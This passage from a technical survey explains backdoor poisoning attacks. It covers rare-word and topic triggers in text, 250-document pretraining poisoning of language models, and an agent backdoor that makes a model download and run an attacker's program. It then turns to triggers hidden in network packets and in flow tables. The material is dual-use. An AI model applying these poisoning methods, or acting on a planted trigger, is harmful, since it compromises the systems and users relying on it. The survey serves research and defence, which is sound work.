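| Poetic style | 84.9% / 32.1% | 55.8% / 4.8% | 83.8% / 9.7% |

The 99.2% for rare words is weak evidence that the test works, because the false alarms show that it flagged nearly everything. It worked better against structure and poetry, which are supposed to be subtler triggers. This is probably because the attacker has to rewrite the whole text, which makes many words slightly odd, whereas one rare word has little effect on the average of a long text. The false alarm rates on the same dataset vary a lot between attacks, so the thresholds may have differed too.

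Triggers that depend on a topic are harder to detect from the wording of the text. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* describes an attack that uses this kind of trigger.

In this 2026 paper, the researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples into 5,040 ordinary mathematics examples and tried to find them with three anomaly detectors and a language model that judged quality. Each method flagged about 2% of the examples, so flagging at random would have found about two of the 100. Most versions of the methods found none. Other defences, such as STRIP-ViTA, look at how the model's answers change instead of how the text reads.

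### What readers notice

Chen, Sun and colleagues also showed 34 students five texts at a time, one of which contained a trigger, and asked them to pick out that text by how natural each one sounded. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

For the sentence in capitals, 97.1% of answers were correct, while ONION caught 3.4% of texts with the same trigger. A reader sees at once that the whole sentence is out of place, but removing one word of it, as ONION does, doesn't make the rest read any better.

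The researchers then replaced the sentence with a remark about seeing the official website for details. Detection fell to 0.441, while the ASR hardly changed, going from 0.820 to 0.797. Rewording the polite sentence in the same way lowered its detection to 0.235, close to guessing. Readers did worse than guessing on both topic triggers.

With 34 readers, 0.441 is 15 correct answers, still more than twice the guessing rate. The readers knew that one text in five had a trigger, so someone skimming a large dataset would probably notice fewer. The new wording is harder to spot partly because many ordinary documents refer readers to an official website, but that also makes accidental activation more likely.

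Liu and colleagues gave a similar task to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, asking whether each robot command had been maliciously modified. It labelled all 185 commands clean, including the 148 with triggers. This isn't very surprising, because Codex saw one command at a time, and "From the robot's perspective," isn't suspicious by itself.

### Why nonsense can be training text

Developers pretrain language models on huge amounts of text, much of it from the web, before training them to follow instructions. Anyone who can publish a web page may be able to add to this text. In a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of every size they tested.

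Anthropic's summary of the study shows one of these documents. It starts with a normal sentence about how plant cells take up phosphate, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and then a jumble of words and symbols from many languages. A person would notice that something is wrong, but the document is still valid training data because a pretraining example has no separate label that could conflict with its text. The model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so whatever comes next in the document counts as the correct answer.

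The web also contains plenty of harmless text that looks like nonsense, such as serial numbers, broken character encodings and badly scanned pages. A filter strict enough to remove all improbable text would also remove some code, tables and writing in rare languages.

Souly and colleagues measured the attack by having the models continue 300 ordinary texts with and without the trigger. A perplexity increase of 50 already meant noticeably worse text, and the successful attacks raised perplexity by more than 200. The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in two other tests. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and a similar-looking phrase did not. In the other, fine-tuning taught a model to comply with harmful requests after the trigger, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

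These experiments placed the poisoned documents directly in the training data, so they don't measure how easily an attacker could get them past the filters. Anthropic similarly says that attackers have more trouble getting their pages into a dataset than writing enough of them.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested that step with comments injected into web pages. Of these pages, 28.8% passed a set of simple rules, 40.4% passed a check for English, and 47.1% passed a quality classifier. If each figure is a share of the pages that reached that stage, about 5.5% passed all three, and an attacker would need roughly 4,600 pages to get 250 through. The gibberish documents might pass less often, because a jumble of many languages could fail the check for English.

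Filters seem to barely distinguish poisoned text from clean text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) compared three published sets of poisoned text with their clean counterparts, and the shares that survived filtering differed by at most 6.4 percentage points. For film-review-style poison with a rare-word trigger, the difference was 3.4 points and came entirely from a perplexity filter that published pipelines leave out.

 

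The same paper ran a widely used quality classifier on text from Poison Fountain, a source of deliberately faulty text. The classifier rated 42.6% of it good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of real English web pages. It gives high scores to text that reads well, whether or not the content is correct.

### Poison written as ordinary prose

A backdoor trigger in text doesn't have to be gibberish or a rare string. Hu and colleagues pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then used only clean data to train the models as agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server.

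They compared two ways of writing the poison. One imitated conversations in which an agent sees the trigger and runs the command. The other stated the connection in ordinary technical documents, such as a note about a routine software fix. They also compared two triggers, the row of half-width full stops and any file path containing the word "anthropic". The table gives the share of prompts on which the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts:

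| Trigger | Imitated conversations | Ordinary documents |
|---|---|---|
| Row of rare full stops | 0.0% | 10.5% |
| File path containing "anthropic" | 3.2% | 92.7% |

The more natural poison was also more effective. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training overwrites a memorised pattern of conversation more easily than something learned as a fact. The path trigger worked equally well with paths that weren't in the poisoned documents, so the model had learned the general pattern.

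The two triggers were tested differently, however. The file path was part of the user's request, while the full stops were in a block of text attached to an unrelated task. Counting an attack as successful if at least one of 32 attempts works also makes it look more reliable than it is on a single attempt. A score of 92.7% is compatible with an average success rate as low as 8% per attempt, and 10.5% with one as low as 0.35%.

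This attack also needs more than 250 poisoned documents. A poisoning rate of 0.1% corresponds to about 500,000 documents here. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the largest model ran the command on 1.4% of prompts, again counting 32 attempts. That was a single training run, and a run with twenty times as much poison reached only 0.8%, so chance plays a large part at these levels.

Cleaning the input is hardly practical against the path trigger, because the agent needs the file path to do its job. Hu and colleagues recommend checking the agent's commands before they run, which works the same way whatever the trigger.

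## Network packets: size limits, header fields and overhead

A text trigger has to get past filters and readers, while a trigger in network traffic also has to leave the traffic working. If a router discards the packet, neither the trigger nor the attacker's data arrives.

Computers send data in packets. Each packet has a payload, which is the data itself, and headers, which hold the information that routers and the receiving computer use to handle it. The header fields include the addresses, the packet's total length and its time-to-live (TTL), which is the number of routers it may still pass before one discards it. A flow is the series of packets that two programs exchange over one connection. Classifiers use flows to identify which application produced encrypted traffic or to detect attacks.

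Some header fields depend on others. A checksum, for example, is a number that the sender computes from other parts of the packet. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the packet if the results differ, so anyone who changes a field must also update the checksum. The checksum makes a poor trigger because some classifiers don't read it. *Less is More* (2025), a method for classifying encrypted traffic, leaves out checksums and sequence numbers because they vary from session to session.

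Every link has a maximum transmission unit (MTU), the largest packet it can carry. On ordinary Ethernet this is 1,500 bytes. Recordings of traffic usually include the 14-byte Ethernet header, so a full packet shows up as 1,514 bytes.

### What a trigger may change

A trigger made of packets has to obey five rules:

1. Sizes change by whole bytes.
2. The recipient must still get all the data. An attacker can pad a packet, but cutting it short loses part of the message.
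3. No packet may exceed the limit.
4. The protocol must keep working. TCP, which carries much of the traffic on the web, opens each connection with a three-packet handshake and numbers every byte it sends. Adding 13 bytes raises the numbers of all later bytes by 13, and the acknowledgements have to match.
5. The delay must be tolerable. Adding 5 milliseconds before each of 256 packets makes a flow about 1.3 seconds longer, which would ruin a phone call but hardly matters for a backup.

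The fifth rule matters most for triggers made of time gaps between packets. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (Ariffin et al., 2026) uses such a trigger. An attacker could produce it on live traffic by pacing the packets without changing their contents.

An attacker who adds the padding inside an application can leave the checksums and sequence numbers to the operating system. But TCP treats the application's data as a continuous stream and sets the packet boundaries, so padding meant for one packet may end up in the next.

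### TrojanFlow and its two clamps

In *TrojanFlow*, Ning, Xin and Wu (2022) turned the first three rules into two equations. Their classifier reads the sizes of $n=256$ consecutive packets. A second network, the generator $G$, reads the sizes $x_t$ of the current flow and the sizes $\hat x_{t-1}$ of the flow before it, which may already contain a trigger. It proposes a number of bytes to add to each packet:

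$$m=\mathrm{clamp}\big(\mathrm{round}(G(\hat x_{t-1},x_t)),\,0,\,\infty\big),$$

$$\hat x_t=\mathrm{clamp}\big(x_t+m_{n+1:2n},\,0,\,v\big).$$

Clamping is another word for clipping. The first equation rounds each proposal to whole bytes and replaces negative ones by zero, since a packet can't shrink without losing data. The generator's output covers both flows, so the second equation adds only the last $n$ values, those for the current flow. It then limits each packet to $v=1{,}514$ bytes. (The paper calls this the MTU, but it includes the Ethernet header.)

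For four packets, the calculation might go like this:

| | Packet 1 | Packet 2 | Packet 3 | Packet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original size | 60 | 1,500 | 1,514 | 400 |
| Proposed addition | 12.6 | −8.2 | 30.0 | 95.4 |
| After rounding and the first clamp | 13 | 0 | 30 | 95 |
| Final size | 73 | 1,500 | 1,514 | 495 |

The third packet can't carry a size signal, because it is already full and the first clamp keeps it from shrinking. A size trigger can therefore change few packets in flows that consist mostly of full ones, such as video downloads. A white pixel is less restricted, because an image trigger can still darken it.

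To produce the new sizes in real traffic, the attacker appends dummy bytes to each packet, and the recipient removes them. This requires an accomplice at the other end, or software there that can recognize the padding.

A TCP acknowledgement with no data and the shortest headers is 54 bytes long, and Ethernet hardware pads it to 60. Adding one byte just replaces a byte of padding, so the size on the wire stays at 60 and the trigger is lost. To bring such a packet to 73 bytes, as in the table, the attacker would have to add 19 bytes instead of 13. The equations don't include this 60-byte minimum.

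### When the classifier sees only part of a flow

An image classifier receives the whole image, but a traffic classifier may start recording in the middle of a flow. Suppose a flow has 512 packets, the trigger is in the last 16, and the classifier reads 256 consecutive packets from a random starting point. Of the 257 possible runs, only 16 contain any of the trigger, and only one contains all of it. If the trigger is spread evenly over the flow, every run contains part of it.

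Ning and colleagues trained the classifier on random segments of traffic. They joined each flow to the one before it and cut out 256 consecutive packets, which they labelled with the target label if the flow was poisoned and the true label otherwise. After each training step, they updated the generator to fool the classifier, with a penalty on the squared size of its additions. This penalty favours many small additions over a few large ones, so the trigger ended up spread over the whole flow, with zero or one byte added to each packet in the example they show.

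They tested this on ten applications from a public traffic dataset, ISCXVPN2016, and compared it with two triggers adapted from attacks on images:

| Trigger | ASR, convolutional network | ASR, recurrent network | Extra data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated for each flow | 99.6% | 99.8% | 0.02% |
| A wave added to the packet sizes | 62.1% | 55.5% | 40.6% |
| 16 full-size packets at the end | 12.2% | 11.8% | 9.2% |

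The last trigger probably failed because of the random segments. The adapted version of this trigger reached 82.6% when Ning and colleagues attacked a classifier that reads the bytes of single packets and doesn't need random segments.

An overhead of 0.02% is one extra byte in every 5,000, which no user would notice. But this attacker trains the classifier and hands it to the victim. The attacker also poisons 20% of the data from the other classes, or about 18% of the whole training set, and tunes the trigger and the classifier to each other. The result therefore doesn't show that a data-only attack would work, since a classifier trained by someone else would be unlikely to learn to respond to a single byte. *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (2023) reports clean-label, data-only attacks at poisoning rates as low as 0.1%, but those alter aggregated flow features, which raise separate problems.

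The test data may also make the attack look more effective than it is, because training and test samples probably shared many packets. Ning and colleagues extracted 200,032 packets and cut them into 10,000 samples of 256 packets each. Without overlap, that many packets would fill only 781 samples, so the average packet appears in about 13 samples unless most samples are largely padding. The paper also lists exactly the same success rates for recognising applications and for identifying VPN traffic, which looks like a copying error.

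The trigger would be harder to use on live traffic than the equations suggest, because the generator needs all 256 sizes before it can compute the first addition. A sender can work out the sizes in advance for a stored file, but not for a live chat.

For the payload version, the paper also doesn't explain how the recipient can recover encrypted bytes that the trigger has changed. The recipient has to undo the changes before decrypting, but the trigger was computed from the original bytes, which the recipient doesn't have.

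Five detection methods all missed the backdoor. Most of them look for one pattern that works on every input, but this attack uses a different pattern for each flow. Retraining the payload classifier on a tenth of the clean data lowered the attack success rate by only 5 percentage points.

### Moving one time-to-live value by one

A header field can hold a trigger that adds no data. In *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems*, Bachl, Hartl and colleagues (2019) planted a backdoor in detectors that label flows as attacks or normal traffic. To set the trigger, they raised the TTL of a flow's first packet by one if it was below 128 and lowered it by one if it was above.

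A sender normally gives every packet in a flow the same TTL, so the standard deviation of the values is zero. If one of $N$ packets differs by 1, it becomes

$$\sigma=\frac{\sqrt{N-1}}{N},$$

which is 0.3 for ten packets and about 0.1 for a hundred. The size of the deviation hardly matters, because almost no clean flow has any. In one of the two public datasets that Bachl and colleagues used, UNSW-NB15, only 7 of more than two million flows had a non-zero deviation. In the other, CIC-IDS-2017, it was 965 of more than 2.3 million.

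A trigger based on the standard deviation of a flow's TTL values is easy to produce, because a program can set the TTL of the packets it sends. Each router lowers the value by one and updates the checksum. If the first packet leaves with a TTL of 65 and the rest with 64, after 12 routers they arrive with 53 and 52, still one apart. A flow with a single packet can't carry the trigger because its standard deviation is always zero.

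The backdoor worked on 99.8 to 100% of triggered attack flows, in both a neural network and a random forest (a collection of decision trees that vote). Accuracy on clean traffic was 98.9 to 99.8%. Bachl and colleagues assume the attacker is a security company selling a backdoored detector, and they give no poisoning rate. The trigger is simple enough that a data-only attacker might also be able to plant the backdoor, but the experiment doesn't show how many poisoned flows that would take.

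They then looked for ways to find or remove the backdoor. A *partial dependence plot* shows how a model's output changes with one feature. To draw it, the defender sets feature $i$ to the value $w$ in every flow, leaves the other features alone and averages the model's predictions:

$$\mathrm{PD}_i(w)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X_1,\dots,X_{i-1},w,X_{i+1},\dots,X_n)\big].$$

The plot for the TTL's standard deviation had a deep notch at certain low values, where the model stopped reporting attacks. There is no good reason for a detector without a backdoor to have such a notch. The plot for the mean TTL also showed a strong dependence, but this was because attack and normal traffic in these datasets had different TTLs, not because of the backdoor. An odd plot therefore shows that a feature needs investigating, but poisoning is only one possible cause.

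Removing the backdoor from the neural network was harder. Pruning, which deletes the neurons that clean data activates least, lowered clean accuracy before it affected the backdoor, because most neurons contributed to both. Further training on clean data took more effort than training a new model.

The random forest was easier to repair. Each tree runs a series of tests on a flow until it reaches a leaf, which gives the classification. Bachl and colleagues removed the leaves that clean validation data used least, expecting the backdoor to have its own leaves. On UNSW-NB15, this reduced the backdoor's success rate to near zero, and accuracy stayed above 99% even with 90% of the leaves removed. On CIC-IDS-2017, the backdoor still worked about 30% of the time. Bachl and colleagues attribute this to the few hundred normal flows with varying TTLs, which depend on some of the same leaves as the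 backdoor.

A simpler remedy is to leave the TTL features out of the detector. Bachl and colleagues point out that their backdoor was possible only because the model had several of these features. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026), a study of misleading shortcuts in encrypted-traffic datasets, found that TTL has limited relevance to classifying traffic. *Less is More* keeps the field because it can reveal something about a packet's route, so dropping it may reduce accuracy on some tasks. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) tests a newer defence on Bachl and colleagues' trigger.

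### Editing a capture before features are computed

*PCAP-Backdoor* (Chathoth and Lee, 2025) comes closer to a data-only attack. The attacker supplies recordings of normal traffic from one device, correctly labelled as normal, and does not control how the victim trains the detector. The attacker knows which features the detector uses but can't alter them directly, so they edit the raw capture (PCAP is a common file format for recorded packets) to change the features the victim computes from it.

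The trigger is a burst of extra packets. Copying existing packets into the file would be easy, but Wireshark, a standard program for inspecting captures, would flag many of them. Its warnings include acknowledgements of data that nobody sent, reused port numbers and packets out of order. Chathoth and Lee therefore build new packets to avoid such warnings. If a packet travels one way, the extra ones have to fit into the gap before the next packet. With a gap $\tau$, a spacing $D$ and a maximum of $B$ packets, the number is

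$$\min\big(B,\lfloor \tau/D\rfloor\big).$$

Only three packets fit in a gap of 7 milliseconds when they are spaced 2 milliseconds apart, even if the maximum is five. If the traffic goes both ways, the method inserts packets in pairs. For TCP, the first packet of each pair is a request to open a connection and the second is a refusal.

A capture that produces no warnings can still look odd. In Chathoth and Lee's example, a ping request and its reply are 74 bytes each. The six packets inserted between them are 150 bytes each, and all are requests, including those that should be replies. The method also pads TCP's opening packets to a fixed length, although such packets rarely carry data. In terms of the four levels of validity, the edited file is well-formed, but an auditor who sorts its packets by size might soon find the trigger.

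With 2% of the training data poisoned, the ASR was 78 to 98% for the four single attacks on an industrial control system. On household devices, it was 92 to 98% for three kinds of attack but only 39% for Mirai, malware that takes over such devices. (The abstract gives a poisoning rate of 1% or less, but these results are for 2%.) Chathoth and Lee suspect that the Mirai data contained too few packets from each device. Placing the trigger packets closer together raised the ASR.

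These rates are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't state whether the ASR counts the inserted packets. The detector uses features from Kitsune, which computes a new set for every packet that arrives, so the detector also classifies each inserted packet. These packets are harmless, so a detector is right to pass them.

The paper also doesn't test triggered traffic on an unpoisoned detector. Extra packets change the averages the detector uses, and that alone might hide an attack. The paper does compare the backdoor with an attack that uses no trigger and relabels malicious traffic as normal, which required changing 15 to 80% of the labels. This shows that the trigger needs less poison, but not whether the backdoor or the extra packets hide the attack.

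The training half of this attack is realistic, because a supplier of training data can edit a file. Using the backdoor later requires sending the extra packets over a live network, but Chathoth and Lee edited recordings for this step too. Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues (2026), in *What is the Problem Space?*, explain why editing a recording isn't the same as sending packets. An attacker controls a computer, not the router that records its traffic. Software can replay an edited capture, but it needs administrator rights, and the packets that reach the router may differ from those in the file. Verkerken and colleagues examined 201 papers on attacks against such detectors by hand, and only 12 used newly collected traffic from a real network.

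### What a trigger costs in traffic

The best figures on overhead come from *TrapFlow* (Liang, Gong and colleagues, 2024), a defence for users of Tor. The Tor network hides which websites its users visit by passing their traffic through several relays. Someone who watches the connection between a user and the first relay can't read the traffic, but can train a classifier to guess the website from the pattern of packets. *TrapFlow* tries to protect the user's privacy by planting a backdoor in that classifier.

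Tor sends data in cells of a fixed size, which rules out a size trigger. Instead, the last relay adds bursts of dummy cells to the traffic coming back from a website. The defender picks one site as the target class and adds the trigger to up to 1% of the visits to that site in the eavesdropper's training data. The labels stay correct because the eavesdropper made the visits and knows the site. Later the relay adds the same kind of trigger to visits to other sites, and the eavesdropper's classifier should mistake them for visits to the target.

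TrojanFlow needs to know the whole flow in advance, but a relay receives a page piece by piece. The practical version of TrapFlow therefore uses a small neural network that calculates how many cells to add from only the traffic so far.

The table compares several defences against a strong eavesdropping method called RF, on a dataset of 95 websites:

| Defence | Extra data | Extra loading time | Eavesdropper's accuracy |
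|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| FRONT (random dummy cells) | 79.0% | 0% | 96.8% |
| Palette (makes groups of sites look alike) | 122.5% | 9.0% | 31.6% |
| Tamaraw (sends cells at a fixed rate) | 143.4% | 28.0% | 9.6% |
| TrapFlow, 4,000 dummy cells | 14.7% | 0% | 16.8% |
| TrapFlow, 20,000 dummy cells | 73.7% | 0% | 5.8% |

The strongest setting cuts accuracy from 99% to about 6% but requires 74% more data. A Tor cell is about half a kilobyte, so 20,000 cells add roughly 10 megabytes to a visit. That is a lot for a trigger, though the older defences in the table add more data or protect less.

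More of TrapFlow's protection comes from the trigger disturbing the traffic than from the backdoor. An unpoisoned classifier's accuracy fell by 82 points, to 17.1%, when Liang and colleagues added the trigger to the traffic it had to identify. For the version of TrapFlow in that comparison, poisoning the classifier lowered accuracy by another 12 points, to 4.7%. Chathoth and Lee didn't run this comparison for PCAP-Backdoor.

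An eavesdropper can respond by retraining the poisoned classifier on a small amount of clean traffic. In tests, this brought RF back up to 22.1% and another method to 28.5%, but a redesigned trigger held both below 10%. A harder test would be an eavesdropper who visits every protected site with the defence on and labels the visits correctly, because the trigger would then appear with every label and no longer indicate the target. Liang and colleagues argue that retraining would still fail, but they didn't test this case.

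On the real Tor network, TrapFlow reduced RF's accuracy from 85.6% to 6.6% and increased page load time by 1.2%. The paper's results section lists 103.5% more data, but its discussion section gives 63.4%. The higher figure is probably right, since further tests at three connection speeds all gave figures between 101% and 105%. The overhead rose because a real relay can't detect exactly when a page starts and finishes loading, so it adds some unnecessary triggers.

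TrojanFlow's 0.02% and TrapFlow's 74% are for different tasks, so their ratio means little. Still, part of the difference is to be expected, because the attackers had different levels of control over the classifier. Ning and colleagues could train it to respond to a single byte, while Liang and colleagues had to make a change that an unknown classifier would pick up by itself, which takes many cells.

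### What the network does to a trigger on the way

Of these four studies, only TrapFlow sent its triggers over a real network, Tor, whose relays pass cells on intact. Ordinary networks can alter packets in transit, and whether a trigger survives depends on which part of the traffic carries it.

As shown above, routing preserves the TTL trigger if all the packets take the same route. If packets in a clean flow take routes of different lengths, they can arrive with different TTLs and set off the backdoor by accident. A *traffic normaliser*, a device that rewrites unusual packets into a standard form, can remove the trigger by giving all packets in a flow the same TTL, but this interferes with tools such as traceroute, which use the field to map a route. Removing the TTL feature from the detector also stops the trigger from working, without changing the traffic.

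Packet sizes are more fragile. Some networks pass connections through a proxy, which receives the data and sends it on over a new connection. The proxy divides the data into new packets, so the original packet sizes and the time gaps between them are lost. Encrypted tunnels can also round sizes up. If a tunnel pads each packet to a multiple of 16 bytes, adding one byte usually leaves the padded size unchanged and occasionally increases it by 16. Rounding has a similar effect on a faint change to a pixel. A trigger that adds zero or one byte to each packet would be unlikely to survive this padding.

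Fragmentation affects the large packets. Suppose a 1,500-byte packet with a 20-byte header reaches a link with an MTU of 1,400. The router can split the 1,480 bytes of payload, but every piece except the last must be a multiple of 8 bytes, so the first fragment carries 1,376 bytes and the second 104. With a header on each, a classifier after that link receives packets of 1,396 and 124 bytes instead of one of 1,500, and every later packet moves one place down its list. Modern TCP senders usually forbid splitting, in which case the router discards the packet and reports the problem to the sender, which switches to smaller packets. In both cases, the limit $v$ in TrojanFlow's second clamp should be the smallest MTU on the route, which the attacker may not know.

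Many firewalls discard packets that don't belong to a connection they have tracked, so they may drop inserted packets. PCAP-Backdoor's packet pairs imitate new connections, which helps them get through. But a device that keeps trying to connect to an address that refuses looks rather like one scanning for open ports, which intrusion detectors are designed to detect.

Ordinary variation in delay changes the gaps between packets, so a trigger that adds 5 milliseconds is hard to recognise on a route where delays vary by 20 milliseconds. The nearest measurements are from Verkerken and colleagues, who tested ten detectors on simulated password-guessing attacks under 24 combinations of delay, loss, corruption and duplication. The detectors had caught more than 99% of the original attacks, but under these conditions one missed the attacks completely and the other nine caught between 72.9% and 99.3%.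 The tests involved no backdoor, and the simulator itself may explain part of the drop. But if network conditions can change whether a detector catches an entire attack, they can probably also mask a trigger of a few bytes or milliseconds. Verkerken and colleagues therefore want researchers to test on the packets that the router captured, even when the attacker started from an edited file.

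## Network flow records and other tables: values the attacker cannot set directly

Many traffic classifiers read only a table of connection data, not the packets themselves. A monitoring program such as Zeek writes one log line per connection, recording its protocol, its duration and the number of packets and bytes sent in each direction. Another program combines these lines into the table's rows. An attacker on the network can open connections but can't set the table's values directly.

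### How three connections become one row

*Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*, by Severi, Boboila and colleagues, uses a typical format in which each row covers the connections that one computer inside the network makes to one destination port during a fixed time window. (The port number indicates the service, such as 443 for encrypted web pages.) The row contains the sum, minimum and maximum of the connections' packets, bytes and durations. It also has counts of connections by protocol and by final state (such as completed or refused), and the number of different outside addresses.

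Suppose a computer makes three connections in one window:

| | Packets sent | Bytes sent | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection 1 | 10 | 2,000 | 1.0 |
| Connection 2 | 4 | 300 | 0.2 |
| Connection 3 | 50 | 40,000 | 12.0 |
| **Sum** | 64 | 42,300 | 13.2 |
| **Minimum** | 4 | 300 | 0.2 |
| **Maximum** | 50 | 40,000 | 12.0 |

An attacker who wants the byte total to be 50,000 needs a fourth connection that sends 7,700 bytes. A packet carries at most about 1,460 bytes of data, so this takes at least six packets, plus a few to open and close the connection. If the attacker uses ten packets over two seconds, the packet total also rises to 74, the total duration to 15.2 seconds and the number of connections to four.

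Other changes are impossible. Adding connections can raise a maximum but not lower it, because connection 3 still sends its 40,000 bytes. Sums and counts can't fall either, and a minimum can fall but not rise. An average can move either way. Here the fourth connection lowers it from 14,100 bytes to 12,500, even though the total rises.

The columns also limit one another. Suppose a row covers $n\geq 2$ connections, the smallest of which sends $m$ bytes and the largest $M$. The other $n-2$ connections each send between $m$ and $M$, so the total $S$ must satisfy

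$$(n-1)\,m+M\;\leq\; S\;\leq\; m+(n-1)\,M .$$

If a row covers three connections with a minimum of 300 and a maximum of 40,000, the total must be between 40,600 and 80,300. No traffic can produce a row that combines these values with a total of 90,000, even if 90,000 is a common total in other rows.

Researchers who work in feature space can ignore these constraints and write the trigger directly into the table. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, for example, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) set the trigger in single columns, such as a flow's duration.

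### Matching a wanted row to real connections

The attacker in Severi and colleagues' study controls one or a few computers on the network and hopes that their traffic ends up in the training data. The attacker can add connections but can't change labels or remove or alter existing connections. The added connections are harmless, so the label "benign" is correct, which makes the attack clean-label. Later, malicious software makes the same extra connections so that the classifier will label its traffic benign too.

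The attacker has a small dataset that resembles the victim's, and prepares the trigger in four steps:

1. They pick the columns that matter most for recognising malicious traffic. If they can query the victim's classifier, they can measure this directly. Otherwise they train a classifier of their own and use its most important columns, which also worked.
2. They choose a high value for each of these columns, the 95th percentile, which only 5% of rows exceed. High values suit an attacker who can only add traffic.
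3. They look for a real row, the *prototype*, that comes close to all these values.
4. They take the connections behind the prototype and reproduce them on a computer they control.

The third step is necessary because percentiles chosen column by column may contradict one another. For example, the chosen values might be two connections, a minimum of 5,000 bytes, a maximum of 40,000 and a total of 60,000. But two connections with that minimum and maximum always total 45,000. A real row can't contain such a contradiction, because real traffic produced it.

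The poisoned row still won't match the prototype, because the computer's own connections are counted in the same row. Suppose the prototype is two connections of 25,000 and 30,000 bytes. Adding them to the three connections above raises the byte total from 42,300 to 97,300 but leaves the maximum at 40,000. The trigger is therefore a fixed set of connections whose effect on the columns varies, so the model has to learn a general tendency, such as high totals, instead of exact values.

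### Making the added connections blend in

A prototype may include connections that don't affect the chosen columns, such as those to other ports. Severi and colleagues' first method of hiding the trigger is to drop these and search for the shortest run of consecutive connections that still produces the wanted values. This leaves less traffic to notice, but the ASR was lower on average, and the resulting rows can still look unusual.

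Their second method keeps the log fields that produce the trigger and generates the others to resemble benign traffic. Generating each field separately would produce impossible records. Suppose half of all connections send 4 packets and 300 bytes, and the other half send 200 packets and 150,000 bytes. If the attacker draws packets and bytes independently, a quarter of the generated connections will have 4 packets and 150,000 bytes, which is far more than 4 packets can hold.

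A *Bayesian network* avoids this by recording which fields depend on which. It writes the probability of a whole log line as a product,

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_k)=\prod_{i=1}^{k}p\big(x_i\mid \text{parents of }x_i\big),$$

where the parents of a field are the fields that it depends on directly. If packets are a parent of bytes, the attacker draws the number of packets first and then draws the bytes from connections with that many packets. Severi and colleagues' network covers the ports, service, protocol, final state, and packets and bytes in each direction. They fix the values that the trigger needs and sample the rest given those values.

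The network learns which values usually occur together but doesn't learn the protocol's rules, and Severi and colleagues acknowledge that the generated connections may violate TCP. For example, a sampled log line might describe a connection that got no reply but received several packets. No ordinary program could produce that line, so the attacker would have to discard it and sample again. Connections copied from real traffic avoid this problem, but they blend in less well than generated ones.

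Copied connections can also be hard to reproduce, because the number of bytes returned depends on the computer at the other end. An attacker who needs particular replies may have to run that computer too.

### Results on botnet traffic

The main tests used CTU-13, a public collection of traffic that includes Neris, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). One of the classifiers used gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Severi and colleagues averaged their results over five runs:

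| Features the classifier reads | Poisoning rate | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Sums, minima, maxima and counts (gradient boosting) | 0.1% | up to 70% |
| Sums, minima, maxima and counts (gradient boosting) | 1% | up to 95% |
| Numbers from an auto-encoder | 1% | 6.6% |
| Numbers from an auto-encoder | 10% | 63.4% |

An auto-encoder is a network that compresses each row into a few numbers and can roughly rebuild the row from them. In the last two lines of the table, the classifier receives only those numbers. The compression preserves what rows usually have in common, so it may lose much of the trigger. Decision trees, by contrast, split the data at thresholds such as "more than 50,000 bytes", which suits a trigger made of high values. An attacker with one or a few computers would probably fail against the auto-encoder, because 10% is a lot of traffic for them to produce.

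Severi and colleagues measured the ASR only on malicious rows that an unpoisoned classifier gets right. This excludes botnet traffic that would have escaped detection anyway. But if they checked those rows before adding the trigger, some of the success could still come from the trigger's extra connections, which may make an attack look more like normal use even to an unpoisoned classifier. The same doubt applies to the packets that Chathoth and Lee inserted.

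They tested stealth in two ways. The first used an *isolation forest*, which repeatedly splits the data at random and treats rows that are isolated after few splits as outliers. They measured its performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over all sensitivity settings. A perfect detector scores 1, and random ranking scores about the poisoning rate, or 0.01 if 1% of the rows are poisoned. The isolation forest scored between 0.045 and 0.099, so even in the best case about nine in ten alarms were false. It may have done better than chance, but not by enough to be useful.

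The second test compared the connections themselves, using the Jensen-Shannon distance between clean and poisoned traffic. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with average $M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$, it is

$$D(P,Q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{M(x)}+\tfrac12\sum_x Q(x)\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}}.$$

The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. With generated triggers, the distances stayed below 0.24, which is the distance between the ordinary training and test data. A defender who set an alarm threshold low enough to catch the poison would therefore also get alarms from normal new traffic.

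However, 0.24 is a generous limit. A field with two possible values moves by about that much when it shifts from an even split to 77% and 23%. The comparison shows that the poison is no more unusual than ordinary changes in this network's traffic, which seem to be large. The same trigger might stand out on a network with steadier traffic.

### Triggers outside and inside a column's range

Some attackers can set values directly, because they supply the finished table or can edit the database. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (Pleiter, Tajalli et al., 2023) compares two kinds of trigger for this attacker. It uses four datasets (forest types, particle collisions, loans and astronomical objects) and mainly tests transformers built for tables.

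An *out-of-bounds* trigger sets a column to a value beyond anything in the data:

$$\delta_j=\max_j+0.1\,(\max_j-\min_j).$$

An *in-bounds* trigger uses values that the columns already contain. Pleiter and colleagues took the three columns that mattered most to the classification and set each to its most common value, the mode. They checked that no clean row had this combination.

A value can be out of bounds and still be valid. In a column of file sizes up to 1,000,000 bytes, the formula gives 1,100,000, which is a slightly larger file, whereas in a column of percentages from 0 to 100 it gives 110, which is impossible. A simple range check would flag both values.

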